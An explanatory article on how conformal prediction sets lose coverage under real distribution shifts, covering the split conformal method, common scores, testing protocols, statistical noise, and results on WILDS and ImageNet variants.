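# Measured coverage of conformal prediction under real dataset shifts

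## What a conformal predictor promises and what the promise rests on

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a prediction set, a set of answers that contains the true answer at a rate the user chooses. A classifier that would otherwise name one disease returns a short list of diseases, and a model that would forecast one price returns an interval of prices. The chosen rate, often 90%, is called the nominal coverage and written 1 − α, where α is the share of misses the user will accept. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out the mathematics in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

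Much of the method's appeal is that its guarantee holds even with a poor model or a small sample, and for any data distribution. It does assume exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases used to set up the predictor and the new case would not change their joint distribution. If a hospital sets up a predictor on its own patients and lends it to a hospital with other scanners and other patients, there is no reason to expect this assumption to hold. The first hospital's data come from the source distribution, and the second's come from the target distribution. Measured coverage, the share of test cases whose prediction set contains the true answer, may then differ from nominal coverage. The coverage gap is nominal minus measured coverage, so it is positive when the sets miss the true answer too often.

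### From scores to a threshold

Most applied work uses split conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) implements it in a few lines of code. The method starts with a trained model and leaves it unchanged.

1. Hold out n labelled cases that the model never saw in training. These are the calibration cases, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest something like 500.
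2. Compute a score for the true answer in each calibration case. The score is a number saying how badly an answer fits the model's prediction, so larger is worse.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new case, score every candidate answer and admit each one whose score is at or below the threshold.

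Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and the score is the size of its error in days. Nineteen calibration patients give these errors, from smallest to largest: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.1, 2.4, 2.8, 3.3, 4.0, 6.5. For 90% coverage the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th error, 4.0 days. If the model predicts a stay of 7 days for the next patient, the prediction set runs from 3 to 11 days.

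The n+1 in the formula matters in small samples. With 20 calibration cases, a plain 90% quantile would pick the 18th score, and average coverage would be 18/21, or 86%. The corrected rank is 19, which gives 19/21, or just over 90%. With eight calibration cases, the corrected rank is nine, but there are only eight scores. By convention, the threshold is then set to infinity, and the prediction set includes every possible answer. A useful 90% set therefore needs at least nine calibration cases.

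### The usual scores

The coverage guarantee holds for any score. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random noise would work, though the sets would then be random samples of the labels, large enough to reach 90% coverage but useless. The score determines how large the sets are and which cases they miss.

For regression, the simplest score is the absolute residual, the distance between the true value and the predicted one. A predicted stay of 7 days and a true stay of 9.5 days give a score of 2.5. With this score, every interval has the same width, even if the outcome is much noisier for some patients than for others. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes two common refinements. One divides the residual by an estimate of the local noise. The other, conformalized quantile regression, starts from a model's estimated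 lower and upper limits and moves both outward or inward by the same amount.

Three scores dominate in classification. THR (also TPS or LAC) is one minus the probability that the model gives to the candidate class, so the prediction set holds every class whose probability passes a cut-off. APS, for adaptive prediction sets, sorts the classes from most to least likely and adds up the probabilities until it reaches the candidate, including the candidate's own. RAPS, the regularised form, adds a penalty of λ for each place that the candidate ranks below a chosen position k. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), who introduced APS in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, illustrate their idea with three classes of probability 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These get the following scores, if λ is 0.1 and k is 1:

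| Class | Probability | THR | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Each score needs its own calibration, so the thresholds are not comparable across columns. If the THR threshold were 0.75, the set would contain A and B.

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) proved in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* that THR's single probability cut-off gives the smallest average set for a given coverage, provided the probabilities are correct. But because the same cut-off applies to easy and hard cases, coverage is uneven between them, and some inputs can get an empty set when no class reaches the cut-off. APS was designed to reduce this unevenness, but its sets can become very long when there are many classes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers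 Using Conformal Prediction*, attribute this to the tail of the ranking, where the order of hundreds of improbable classes is mostly random. If the true class is deep in that tail for enough calibration images, the threshold must rise to include it, and every set grows. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, APS sets from one network averaged 19 labels at 90% coverage, while RAPS sets averaged 2.

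Implementations differ in ways that can make comparisons misleading. Some use the probability itself as the THR score, so larger scores are better and the inequality is reversed. The original APS counts only a random fraction of the candidate's own probability, which removes a tendency to over-cover but sometimes produces an empty set. In the example above, a cut-off of 0.5 would give an empty set one time in six.

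### What the guarantee says

If n calibration cases and one new case are exchangeable, the prediction set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. If no two scores tie, the probability is exactly ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n+1). With 500 calibration cases and a nominal rate of 90%, the probability is 451/501, or 90.02%.

The probability averages over both new cases, easy and hard alike, and the calibration samples that the user might have drawn. Someone who calibrates once has one threshold, and its long-run coverage will be somewhat above or below 90%. According to *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026), how stable that coverage is depends on the size of the calibration sample.

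Averaging over cases gives marginal coverage, which can be high even when coverage of some classes is very poor. If 95% of patients are healthy, a predictor that always answers "healthy" has marginal coverage of 95% and never covers a sick patient. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (Kasa and Taylor, 2023) reports a similar gap for THR calibrated on PlantNet-300k, a collection of plant photographs in which 80% of the species account for only 11% of the images. With one network, overall coverage was 89.9%, close to the 90% target, but the average of the per-species coverages was 50.5%, and 72% of species fell below 90%. The 72% figure overstates the problem, because the rare species have only a handful of test images each and a single miss can put a species below 90%. Small test samples explain the low average less easily.

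### Where exchangeability enters

The proof starts with the 19 calibration scores from the hospital example and a twentieth, the score of the new patient's true length of stay. The prediction set contains the true length of stay exactly when this new score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score, which means it is among the 18 smallest of all twenty. If the twenty patients are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to take any of the twenty ranks, so the chance of a rank from 1 to 18 is 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise this chance. The general argument, which *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out, replaces 18/20 with ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1).

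The argument uses exchangeability only to show that every rank is equally likely. No other step depends on the data or on the quality of the model. A bad model makes large errors on both the calibration cases and the new case, so its interval is wide but still has correct coverage.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cases drawn without replacement from a fixed pool. Randomly splitting a single dataset into calibration and test cases therefore makes the two exchangeable by construction. Coverage close to 90% on such a split confirms that the code works, but does not indicate what coverage would be at another hospital. Exchangeability can also fail without any change of setting. If the calibration cases were also used for training, the model will have overfitted to them, so their scores and the resulting threshold will tend to be too low.

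### Coverage on a target

When the new case comes from a different distribution, its score no longer has an equal chance of each rank. Its chance of falling below the threshold depends on how the true-answer scores are distributed on the target. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, write this as an identity in which coverage on the target equals the share of target scores at or below the source threshold. A shift in the images, patients or questions therefore affects coverage only by moving true-answer scores across the threshold. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, make the same point and work with score distributions for every type of shift.

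Suppose a regression model's absolute errors on the source follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so small errors are common and large ones are increasingly rare. The share of errors no larger than t is 1 − e^(−t/m). This reaches 90% at t = 2.303m, so with plenty of calibration data the threshold will be about 2.303 times the mean error. If the errors on the target are also exponential but their mean is 50% larger, coverage falls to 1 − e^(−2.303/1.5), or 78%. If the mean doubles, coverage is 68%, and the interval would have to be twice as wide to restore 90%. If the mean halves, coverage is 99% and the intervals are wider than necessary.

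Choosing a stricter nominal rate gives only limited protection in this example. At a nominal 99%, doubled errors reduce coverage to 90%. The gap is 9 percentage points, compared with 22 at a nominal 90%, but misses become ten times as frequent as planned, compared with about three times. A user who chose 99% because misses are dangerous will probably care more about the increase in misses. Real errors need not be exponential or keep their shape under a shift, so the size of the coverage loss has to be measured. Kasa and Taylor found coverage below target on all the shifted versions of ImageNet that they tried.

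The identity also implies that a shift leaves coverage unchanged if it leaves the distribution of true-answer scores unchanged, even if the new data look very different. Coverage at a single nominal rate requires only that the same share of scores stay below the threshold. Detecting a shift is therefore a different task from detecting a loss of coverage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, a 2026 case study on COVID-19, found that two standard shift detectors flagged a shift on every task but could not distinguish the tasks where coverage collapsed from those where it held up.

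The total variation distance between the two data distributions limits how much coverage can be lost. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) gives a short proof that average coverage on the target is at least 1 − α minus this distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event and runs from 0 to 1. The same argument works with the distance between the score distributions, which is never larger and can be much smaller. For the exponential errors that double, the distance between the scores is 0.25, so the bound is 65%, while the true coverage is 68%. If a new scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image and the model ignores the corner, the two image distributions have no image in common. Their distance is then 1, so a bound computed from the images is uninformative, although coverage has not changed. Correia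 and Louizos add that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without the densities.

### Kinds of shift

Researchers sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and answers has changed. The definitions of covariate, label and concept shift below follow *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025).

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but a given input has the same chance of each answer as before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and goes to work at night.
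- Label shift: the frequencies of the answers change, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same. A disease may be three times as common in a specialist clinic as in the general practice that supplied the calibration cases, with the same symptoms in both places.
- Concept shift: the inputs stay the same and the answers that belong to them change. A new guideline that lowers the cut-off for diabetes gives some patients a different correct diagnosis for the same blood test.
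- Subpopulation shift: the proportions of certain groups change while each group stays as it was. A hospital that used to see mostly adults may start to see mostly children.

Subpopulation shift is also a covariate shift when the inputs reveal the group, and a label shift when the groups are the labels themselves. Marginal coverage can fall when the mix of groups changes, even if coverage within each group stays the same. Suppose the sets cover 95% of adults and 75% of children. Marginal coverage is 90% with three adults to every child, but 80% if the proportions are reversed. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, a 2025 study, resampled its ordinary test images to a different mix of diagnoses. Coverage fell below the guaranteed rate, although the images themselves were no different from the calibration images.

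Concept shift is also hard to detect. If the inputs and the threshold stay the same, so do the prediction sets, and their size gives no sign that they now miss the true label more often. Detecting the extra misses requires fresh labels.

Real changes often fit none of these definitions neatly. Siahkali and colleagues study a case in which each answer stays as frequent as before, but the images that belong to it look different. This should be common with new cameras or scanners. The chance of each answer given the image may then change too, so the case is generally neither covariate shift nor label shift. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a correction, since one that works for one kind of shift may do nothing for another.

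In theory, stronger forms of coverage protect against any shift of a given type. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that a predictor with 90% coverage within every class keeps 90% coverage under any label shift, and that one with 90% coverage at every possible input keeps it under any covariate shift. Coverage within every class is attainable, but the prediction sets become very large unless there are many calibration cases per class. For coverage at every input, Sadinle and colleagues cite a result that, when inputs are continuous, a method that guaranteed it for all data distributions would have to return the full list of labels every time.

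## Setting up a coverage test on shifted data

A coverage test on shifted data measures the coverage a user gets after calibrating a predictor on data from one distribution and using it, unchanged, on data from another. It has four steps.

1. Fix the model, the score and the threshold, using source data only.
2. Measure coverage on source cases that played no part in training or calibration. It should be close to nominal.
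3. Apply the same threshold to the target cases.
4. Report coverage and set size for source and target, then break coverage down by class, group and site.

Kasa and Taylor followed this order in their ImageNet study. They set each threshold on half of the ImageNet validation images, checked it on the other half, and then used it unchanged on every shifted dataset. Coverage on the other half was between 89.8% and 90.0% for all six networks and three scores, so a bug is unlikely to explain the coverage losses they found on the shifted datasets.

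### What has to stay fixed

In step 1, "the model" means everything between the raw input and the score. This includes the network's weights, image resizing, the length penalty in RAPS, and any temperature (a number that sharpens or softens all the predicted probabilities). A tester who refits any of these on target data is already partly correcting the predictor for the shift.

The ImageNet-V2 experiment in the 2020 paper that introduced RAPS does not test coverage under shift, though it is easy to misread it that way. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of test photographs, whose makers followed ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could. Angelopoulos and colleagues repeatedly drew 5,000 of these images for calibration and another 5,000 for evaluation, and found coverage of about 90%. Because both samples came from ImageNet-V2, theory predicts 90% however far ImageNet-V2 is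 from ImageNet. The paper itself states that coverage holds as long as the calibration images come from the new distribution. The experiment does give some idea of how much larger the prediction sets must be to restore coverage. With one network, RAPS sets averaged 5.7 labels on ImageNet-V2, compared with 2.1 on ImageNet.

People also calibrate on the target data by accident. If someone pools the records of five hospitals, shuffles them and splits them at random, all five hospitals will appear in both the calibration and test sets. The records have to be divided by hospital before any random split.

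Tuning on the target is a milder version of the same error. If a method has an adjustable parameter, trying enough values will probably turn up one that gives 90% coverage on the target. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports coverage and set size over a range of values for two parameters on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs whose test images come from cameras that the model has never seen. At 90% coverage, the prediction sets contain about 7 of the 182 possible labels. But choosing the parameter values that give this result requires labeled images from the new cameras, so 7 labels is what the method could achieve with settings chosen well in hindsight.

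*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes ten datasets with natural shifts and provides a separate shifted validation set for tuning. In iWildCam, one of the ten, the validation set covers 32 cameras and the final test set covers 48 others. Koh and colleagues ask developers to leave the final test set alone until the end.

### Checking the source

If coverage on held-out source cases is far from the nominal level, the most likely cause is a bug. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend repeating the random split many times and comparing the average coverage with simulated coverage for exchangeable data.

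The way the source data was split can also make this check fail. iWildCam has two held-out sets from the training cameras, taken on different days. Koh and colleagues' standard model correctly identified 82.5% of the images in one and 75.7% in the other. A threshold calibrated on the first set could easily under-cover on the second, even if the code has no bugs and the cameras are the same.

Calibration data can also be too similar to the training data, which is harder to notice. In Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes, the held-out source patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches can overlap. In RxRx1, which has microscope images of cells after 1,139 genetic treatments, the source test images show the same wells as the training images. As with calibration cases reused from training, the threshold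 is likely to be too low. The source check will still pass, because its test cases have the same flaw. Any loss of coverage at a new hospital will then combine the effects of new slides and a new hospital. To separate them, the tester has to keep some whole slides out of training and calibrate on those.

### When the target is a different task

When a shifted dataset contains only some of the source classes, source coverage on those classes is a better baseline than the nominal level. ImageNet-R (drawings, cartoons and other renderings) and ImageNet-A (photographs that a standard network misclassifies) each contain only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, whereas the 90% coverage on the source is an average over all 1,000. Suppose coverage of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R is 94% on ordinary photographs and 70% on the renderings. The change of style then lowers coverage by 24 points, although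 the gap from nominal is 20.

The tester should also state whether the predictor can still return the other 800 labels. Removing them makes the task easier, and few users would know in advance which classes will never occur. It is a worse problem if the correct label is missing from the model's list, because the prediction set will then always miss it. Koh and colleagues removed iWildCam test images whose species did not occur in training, so coverage might be lower at a newly installed camera than on the benchmark.

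Accuracy can drop on a target dataset because of the shift or because the target is harder for any model. Koh and colleagues separate the two by adding some target data to the training set and measuring how much accuracy recovers. On Camelyon17, moving one of the test hospital's ten slides into training raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the original loss came from the shift. A user deciding whether to trust the prediction sets needs to know the gap between measured and nominal coverage, whatever its cause. The cause matters more for fixing the gap, since better training could help if the shift is responsible but might do little if the target is harder.

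Labels can also change meaning, as in concept shift. David, Kundaje and colleagues warn in *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, a set of slides on WILDS, that medical datasets covering several hospitals or periods also contain changes in label definitions and clinical procedures. If the new hospital counts borderline lesions as cancer and the predictor has to follow that definition, the extra misses are a real gap, but they are a measurement error if both hospitals mean the same thing and only record it differently. iWildCam has this problem on a small scale because some ecologists label every frame in a burst with the animal's name, even frames where it has already left, while others label frame by frame. It is worth asking an expert to relabel a random sample of target cases by the source's rules, without seeing the prediction sets.

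### Coverage and set size together

A predictor that returns every label has 100% coverage, so comparing methods on coverage alone favours whichever has the largest sets. On ImageNet-R, Kasa and Taylor found that with one network, THR covered 50% of images with sets averaging 3.4 labels, while APS covered 71% with sets averaging 27. Both missed the 90% target, and these results don't show which score is better. A fairer comparison recalibrates both scores on labelled target data until they have equal coverage, then compares set sizes. This comparison no longer tests coverage under shift, so its results belong in a separate table.

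*Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) reports both coverage and set size for five methods on RxRx1, so readers can see that its own method does not achieve better coverage by producing larger sets.

### Telling a gap from noise

If m independent test cases each have probability p of being covered, measured coverage has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/m). For 500 cases and p = 0.9, this is 1.3 percentage points. If true coverage is 90%, measured coverage will usually fall between 87.4% and 92.6%. A result of 88% is therefore weak evidence that true coverage is below 90%, while 84% is strong evidence. Reducing the standard error to half a percentage point requires 3,600 cases.

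This leaves out the variation that comes from the calibration sample. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the exact distribution of measured coverage for exchangeable data, including variation from both the calibration and test samples. The distribution depends only on the nominal rate and the two sample sizes. With 500 calibration and 500 test cases, its standard deviation is 1.9 percentage points. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the same distribution and warns that small test sets widen it.

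Repeating the calibration split, as Kasa and Taylor did ten times, averages out only the variation from calibration. The sampling error from the target images remains because every repetition uses the same images.

The larger danger is treating related cases as independent. A model that predicts poorly on one patient's tissue will probably miss many patches from that patient. If each patient contributes k cases, and misses on two cases from the same patient have correlation ρ, the variance of measured coverage is 1 + (k−1)ρ times as large as for independent cases. With 50 patches from each of ten patients and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 10.8. The 500 patches then carry about as much information as 46 independent ones, and the standard error is 4.4 percentage points instead of 1.3.

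Camelyon17 is an extreme case because its 85,054 test patches come from ten slides. At 90% coverage, the formula for independent cases gives a standard error of 0.1 points. But if coverage varied between slides with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the average across slides would be 2.5 points, about 25 times as large.

The usual remedy is to resample whole clusters:

1. List the clusters in the target set, such as patients.
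2. Draw the same number of clusters at random with replacement, keeping all the cases in each one.
3. Compute coverage with the original threshold.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Which clusters to resample depends on the claim. The tester can resample patients for a claim about one hospital, but a claim about hospitals in general requires resampling whole hospitals, because patients from the same hospital share its scanners, staff and local population. Ten clusters are too few for a reliable interval, so it is better to report all ten results as well. Data from a single hospital cannot be used to estimate how hospitals vary. In Camelyon17, the same models averaged 84.9% accuracy at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital, which Koh and colleagues had chosen because its patches looked most distinctive.

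Test results also vary between training runs. Ten runs of the Camelyon17 model that differed only in their random seeds had test accuracies with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. A claim that a method keeps its coverage under shift therefore needs several training runs, although one is enough for a claim about a single finished model.

### Averages that hide misses

Suppose the target data come from two hospitals with 500 patients each, and nominal coverage is 90%. The prediction sets contain the true answer for 490 patients at the first hospital (98%) and 410 at the second (82%). Pooled coverage is 900 of 1,000 patients, or exactly 90%, so the pooled gap is zero even though the second hospital has nine times as many misses as the first. Adding more patients from both hospitals would make the pooled estimate more precise without revealing the problem. Pooling can also mislead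 a comparison of methods. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooled and within-hospital results can rank two methods in opposite orders.

Changes in coverage can also cancel out between classes. Suppose a clinic with a new camera supplies 1,000 skin images, 800 benign and 200 of melanoma. On the source data, the prediction sets covered 90% of each class. On the target data, they cover 780 benign images and 120 melanomas, so marginal coverage is still 90%, but coverage of melanoma has fallen to 60%. Averaging the two class coverages gives 79%, which reveals the loss, but averaging over sites would not have revealed the loss in the example of the two hospitals. Only separate figures for each class and site reliably show such losses.

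Overcoverage in some groups can also cancel undercoverage in others when there is no shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues grouped ImageNet results by set size and found that a heavily penalised version of RAPS covered 90% of images overall, but 93% of those with at most one label in the set and 83% of those with four to six. Grouping by set size is useful for target data with no recorded sites or patient groups, because the groups come from the predictor's output.

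*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) found that the coverage of ordinary split conformal prediction on RxRx1 varied widely across experiments and cell types. On the same data, the likelihood-ratio study averages the absolute deviations from nominal coverage, so that overcoverage and undercoverage don't cancel. The average was 5.4 points for split conformal prediction. Sampling noise keeps this average above zero in practice, and with 500 independent cases per site, even sets with exactly nominal coverage would show about 1.1 points.

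If a class has 30 test images and true coverage of 90%, its measured coverage will fall below 90% about 35% of the time, so a count of classes below 90% means little without the count expected by chance. The lowest result among many groups will also tend to be low by chance. Among twenty hospitals with 500 patients each and true coverage of 90%, the lowest measured coverage would average about 87.5%. The breakdown also has to cover both source and target data, because a class with 70% coverage on the target data may have had 70% on the source data too.

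### WILDS as a test bed

WILDS suits this protocol because each case has a label for its domain, such as the camera, hospital or reviewer it came from. The benchmark also supplies fixed splits and trained models. WILDS 2.0 later added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets, which helps in testing corrections that use unlabelled target data. The labelled data did not change, so older results remain comparable.

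Its tasks differ in how much they can reveal about coverage.

| Task | Answer to cover | What is new in the test set | Value for a coverage test |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | One of 182 labels, mostly species | 48 cameras | High, with many labels and many sites |
| RxRx1 | One of 1,139 treatments | 14 experiments | High, but one of the four cell types has a single test experiment |
| FMoW | One of 62 land uses in satellite images | Later years | High, with results by world region |
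| PovertyMap | A wealth index | Countries | Suits intervals, but countries are few |
| Amazon | One to five stars | Reviewers | Moderate, and mainly by reviewer |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Articles | Low overall, higher by the identity groups that comments mention |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or not | One hospital | Low, with ten slides and two labels |

With two labels, a prediction set can hold only neither, one or both, so set size separates methods poorly. Py150, a code-completion task, is usable if the tester resamples whole code repositories. The remaining two tasks first need a definition of coverage, because GlobalWheat involves predicting boxes around every wheat head in an image, and OGB-MolPCBA involves predicting 128 yes-or-no results per molecule, some of which are missing from the data.

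iWildCam is a popular choice, but its results are often not comparable. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) samples 20 source and 20 target locations, sets nominal coverage at 80%, and finds significant undercoverage for split conformal prediction over 30 trials. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) keeps only the three most common classes, which is a much easier task than choosing among 182. Correia and Louizos run one test with the natural change of cameras and another in which they also alter the label frequencies, so the second mixes a natural shift with a synthetic one. Whatever the version, about a third of the images are empty frames and the number of images per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494. A few busy cameras and the "empty" label can dominate marginal coverage.

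Koh and colleagues chose datasets for WILDS on which accuracy dropped substantially, and left out others, including driving scenes in different weather, on which it did not. An average coverage gap over WILDS would therefore probably overstate the typical loss of coverage under natural shifts. An accuracy drop also doesn't guarantee a coverage gap. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* found coverage close to nominal on CivilComments and Amazon. For both datasets, the drop that WILDS reports is between average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served people. On CivilComments, accuracy is 92.2% overall and 56.0% for the worst group. A test on these two datasets should therefore measure coverage by group.

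### Reporting checklist

- **Source and target:** where and when each was collected, and whether the shift is natural or synthetic.
- **Data used for fitting:** which data set the weights, temperature, score parameters and threshold, and whether any came from the target.
- **Labels:** which classes occur in the target, which labels the predictor may return, and whether both sites define them alike.
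- **Source check:** coverage on held-out source cases, with the calibration and test sample sizes.
- **Main result:** nominal coverage, measured coverage and set size, for source and target.
- **Breakdown:** coverage and number of cases for each site, class and group, on source and target.
- **Uncertainty:** an interval from resampling whole clusters, with the type and number of clusters.
- **Repetitions:** what changed between repeated trials, such as the calibration split, the training run or the target sample.
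- **Repairs:** results after any recalibration or tuning on the target, in a separate table.

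## Testing image classifiers on variants of ImageNet

Several research groups have built test sets that keep ImageNet's labels but change the images, so a predictor calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs can run on them unchanged.

### The test collections

- **ImageNet-V2**, the repeat of ImageNet's own collection procedure, contains 10,000 new photographs of the 1,000 classes. Subjects and style should be the same, but standard models are clearly less accurate on it.
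- **ImageNet-Sketch** contains sketches of the same 1,000 classes, about 50 for each. The objects and their scale match ImageNet's, but most of the colour and texture is gone.
- **ImageNet-R** contains 30,000 artworks in 200 of the classes. Both the style and the mix of classes change.
- **ImageNet-A** contains 7,500 photographs in 200 classes. Its makers kept images that people can classify but that ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, gets wrong. The style stays photographic and the difficulty rises.
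- **BREEDS** is a family of datasets that reuses ImageNet's own photographs under broader labels. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, give the example of domestic cats in the Living-17 dataset. The source images show tiger cats and Egyptian cats, while the target images show Persian and Siamese cats.

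ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are natural shifts because their makers gathered new images. ImageNet-A and BREEDS consist of unaltered photographs, but their shifts are partly synthetic because the experimenters created the difference from the source data by how they selected those photographs.

### Networks trained on ImageNet

The baseline comes from a 2023 study by Kasa and Taylor, who set thresholds on ordinary ImageNet images for a nominal coverage of 90%. They tested two ResNets and four vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table shows coverage for ResNet-50 and for the most accurate transformer, ViT-B, with average set size in brackets.

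| Test images | ResNet-50, THR | ResNet-50, APS | ViT-B, THR | ViT-B, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.9% (2.05) | 89.9% (9.1) | 90.0% (1.19) | 90.0% (4.6) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 80.9% (2.46) | 86.3% (15.8) | 80.5% (1.22) | 87.7% (9.1) |
| ImageNet-R | 50.4% (3.37) | 71.0% (26.6) | 58.1% (0.95) | 83.6% (27.5) |
| ImageNet-A | 2.9% (3.08) | 20.3% (16.1) | 48.6% (1.20) | 80.3% (16.4) |

Only one of the 54 results, which cover six networks, three scores and three shifted datasets, reached 90% coverage. That result came from DeiT-S, a small transformer, using APS on ImageNet-V2, with prediction sets that averaged 133 labels. A follow-up by Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, repeats the THR figures for ResNet-50: 81% on ImageNet-V2, 50% on ImageNet-R and 3% on ImageNet-A.

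On V2, all six networks lost about the same amount of coverage with THR and ended between 80.5% and 81.5%. Someone who collects new photographs by the original procedure could therefore see nearly twice as many misses as planned. Kasa and Taylor remark that it is hard to establish whether V2 comes from a different distribution, but their coverage figures are strong evidence that it does. With 25,000 calibration images and 10,000 test images, exchangeable data would almost always give a coverage between 89% and 91%, so 81% is incompatible with exchangeability, though it doesn't show how the distributions differ.

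Raising the nominal coverage to 99% helped only partly. ResNet-50's prediction sets included the correct label for 97% of V2 images, so misses were three times as frequent as planned, and the sets averaged 51 labels. Kasa and Taylor also tried conformal training, which trains the network to produce small sets. This reduced the average set size on V2 to 47 labels, and coverage was again 97%.

ResNet-50's coverage on ImageNet-A was 3% largely because the collection's makers chose images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Its accuracy on them is 0.03%, so the true class is almost always its second choice or lower, and the THR prediction sets held only about three labels. ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family, covered 18% with THR, and the four transformers covered between 38% and 49%. Any network whose mistakes differ from ResNet-50's has an advantage here, so the results are a poor basis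 for ranking designs. ViT-B's 49% is better evidence of how much difficult photographs reduce coverage, though a collection of failures probably still overstates the loss on new photographs in general.

### Why APS loses less coverage

APS sets grow when a model spreads its probability over many classes. Suppose a network assigns a cartoon image a probability of about 0.1 for each of ten classes. THR with a probability cut-off of 0.3 returns an empty set, because no class reaches the cut-off. APS with a threshold of 0.95 adds classes as long as their total probability stays within 0.95, so it returns nine. RAPS with the same threshold also adds a penalty to the total for each place below the second. With the penalty of 0.1 per place that Kasa and Taylor used for transformers, it returns five.

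With ViT-B on ImageNet-R, THR reached 58% coverage with about one label per image, RAPS 68% with 3.2 labels, and APS 84% with 27.5. Yilmaz and Heckel report that scores that give smaller sets generally tend to have larger coverage gaps under the same shift. However, a user who has to act on 27 candidate labels may get little from the extra coverage.

Larger APS sets protect against errors the network makes with low confidence, but not against those it makes with high confidence. If the network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.94 and the right class 0.03, the running total at the right class is 0.97, which is over the threshold of 0.95. APS then returns only the wrong class, a set as small as it would return for an easy photograph.

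### Sketches and unfamiliar breeds

On ImageNet-Sketch, Yilmaz and Heckel measured 64% coverage for APS and 38% for both THR and RAPS, again at a nominal 90% and without any correction. Their ImageNet experiments used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, two convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet photographs.

Yilmaz and Heckel's result on Living-17 is more surprising, because neither the labels nor the photographic style changes. They trained a small ResNet from scratch on the source breeds, calibrated it on the same breeds and tested it on the others. APS coverage fell from 90% to 68%, although there are only 17 labels to choose from. Confident errors are a likely reason, because APS adds few labels to a confident prediction, and they note that a well-trained classifier tends to be very confident when the classes are few and distinct.

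Living-17 is also a harsher test than most changes in the mix of groups. Persian cats go from none of the domestic cats in the source data to about half in the target data, so the network was not trained on any. If the source data had included some, they would have influenced both the network and the threshold, and coverage would probably have fallen less.

### Foundation models

A foundation model is trained on a very large and varied dataset before being adapted to a particular task. That dataset often includes drawings and sketches as well as photographs, so one might expect these models to keep their coverage better.

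Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, examined 17 vision foundation models and reported detailed shift results for three. DINOv2 and VICReg had been trained on unlabeled images, and CLIP on images paired with captions. The researchers left each model unchanged and trained a single layer on top to produce class probabilities. With APS, coverage was 88% to 90% on ImageNet-Sketch, 90% to 93% on ImageNet-R and 88% to 91% on ImageNet-A, far higher than for the ImageNet-trained networks. However, the APS sets on ImageNet-A averaged 25 to 60 labels, and coverage with THR still fell to between 53% and 65% on that dataset.

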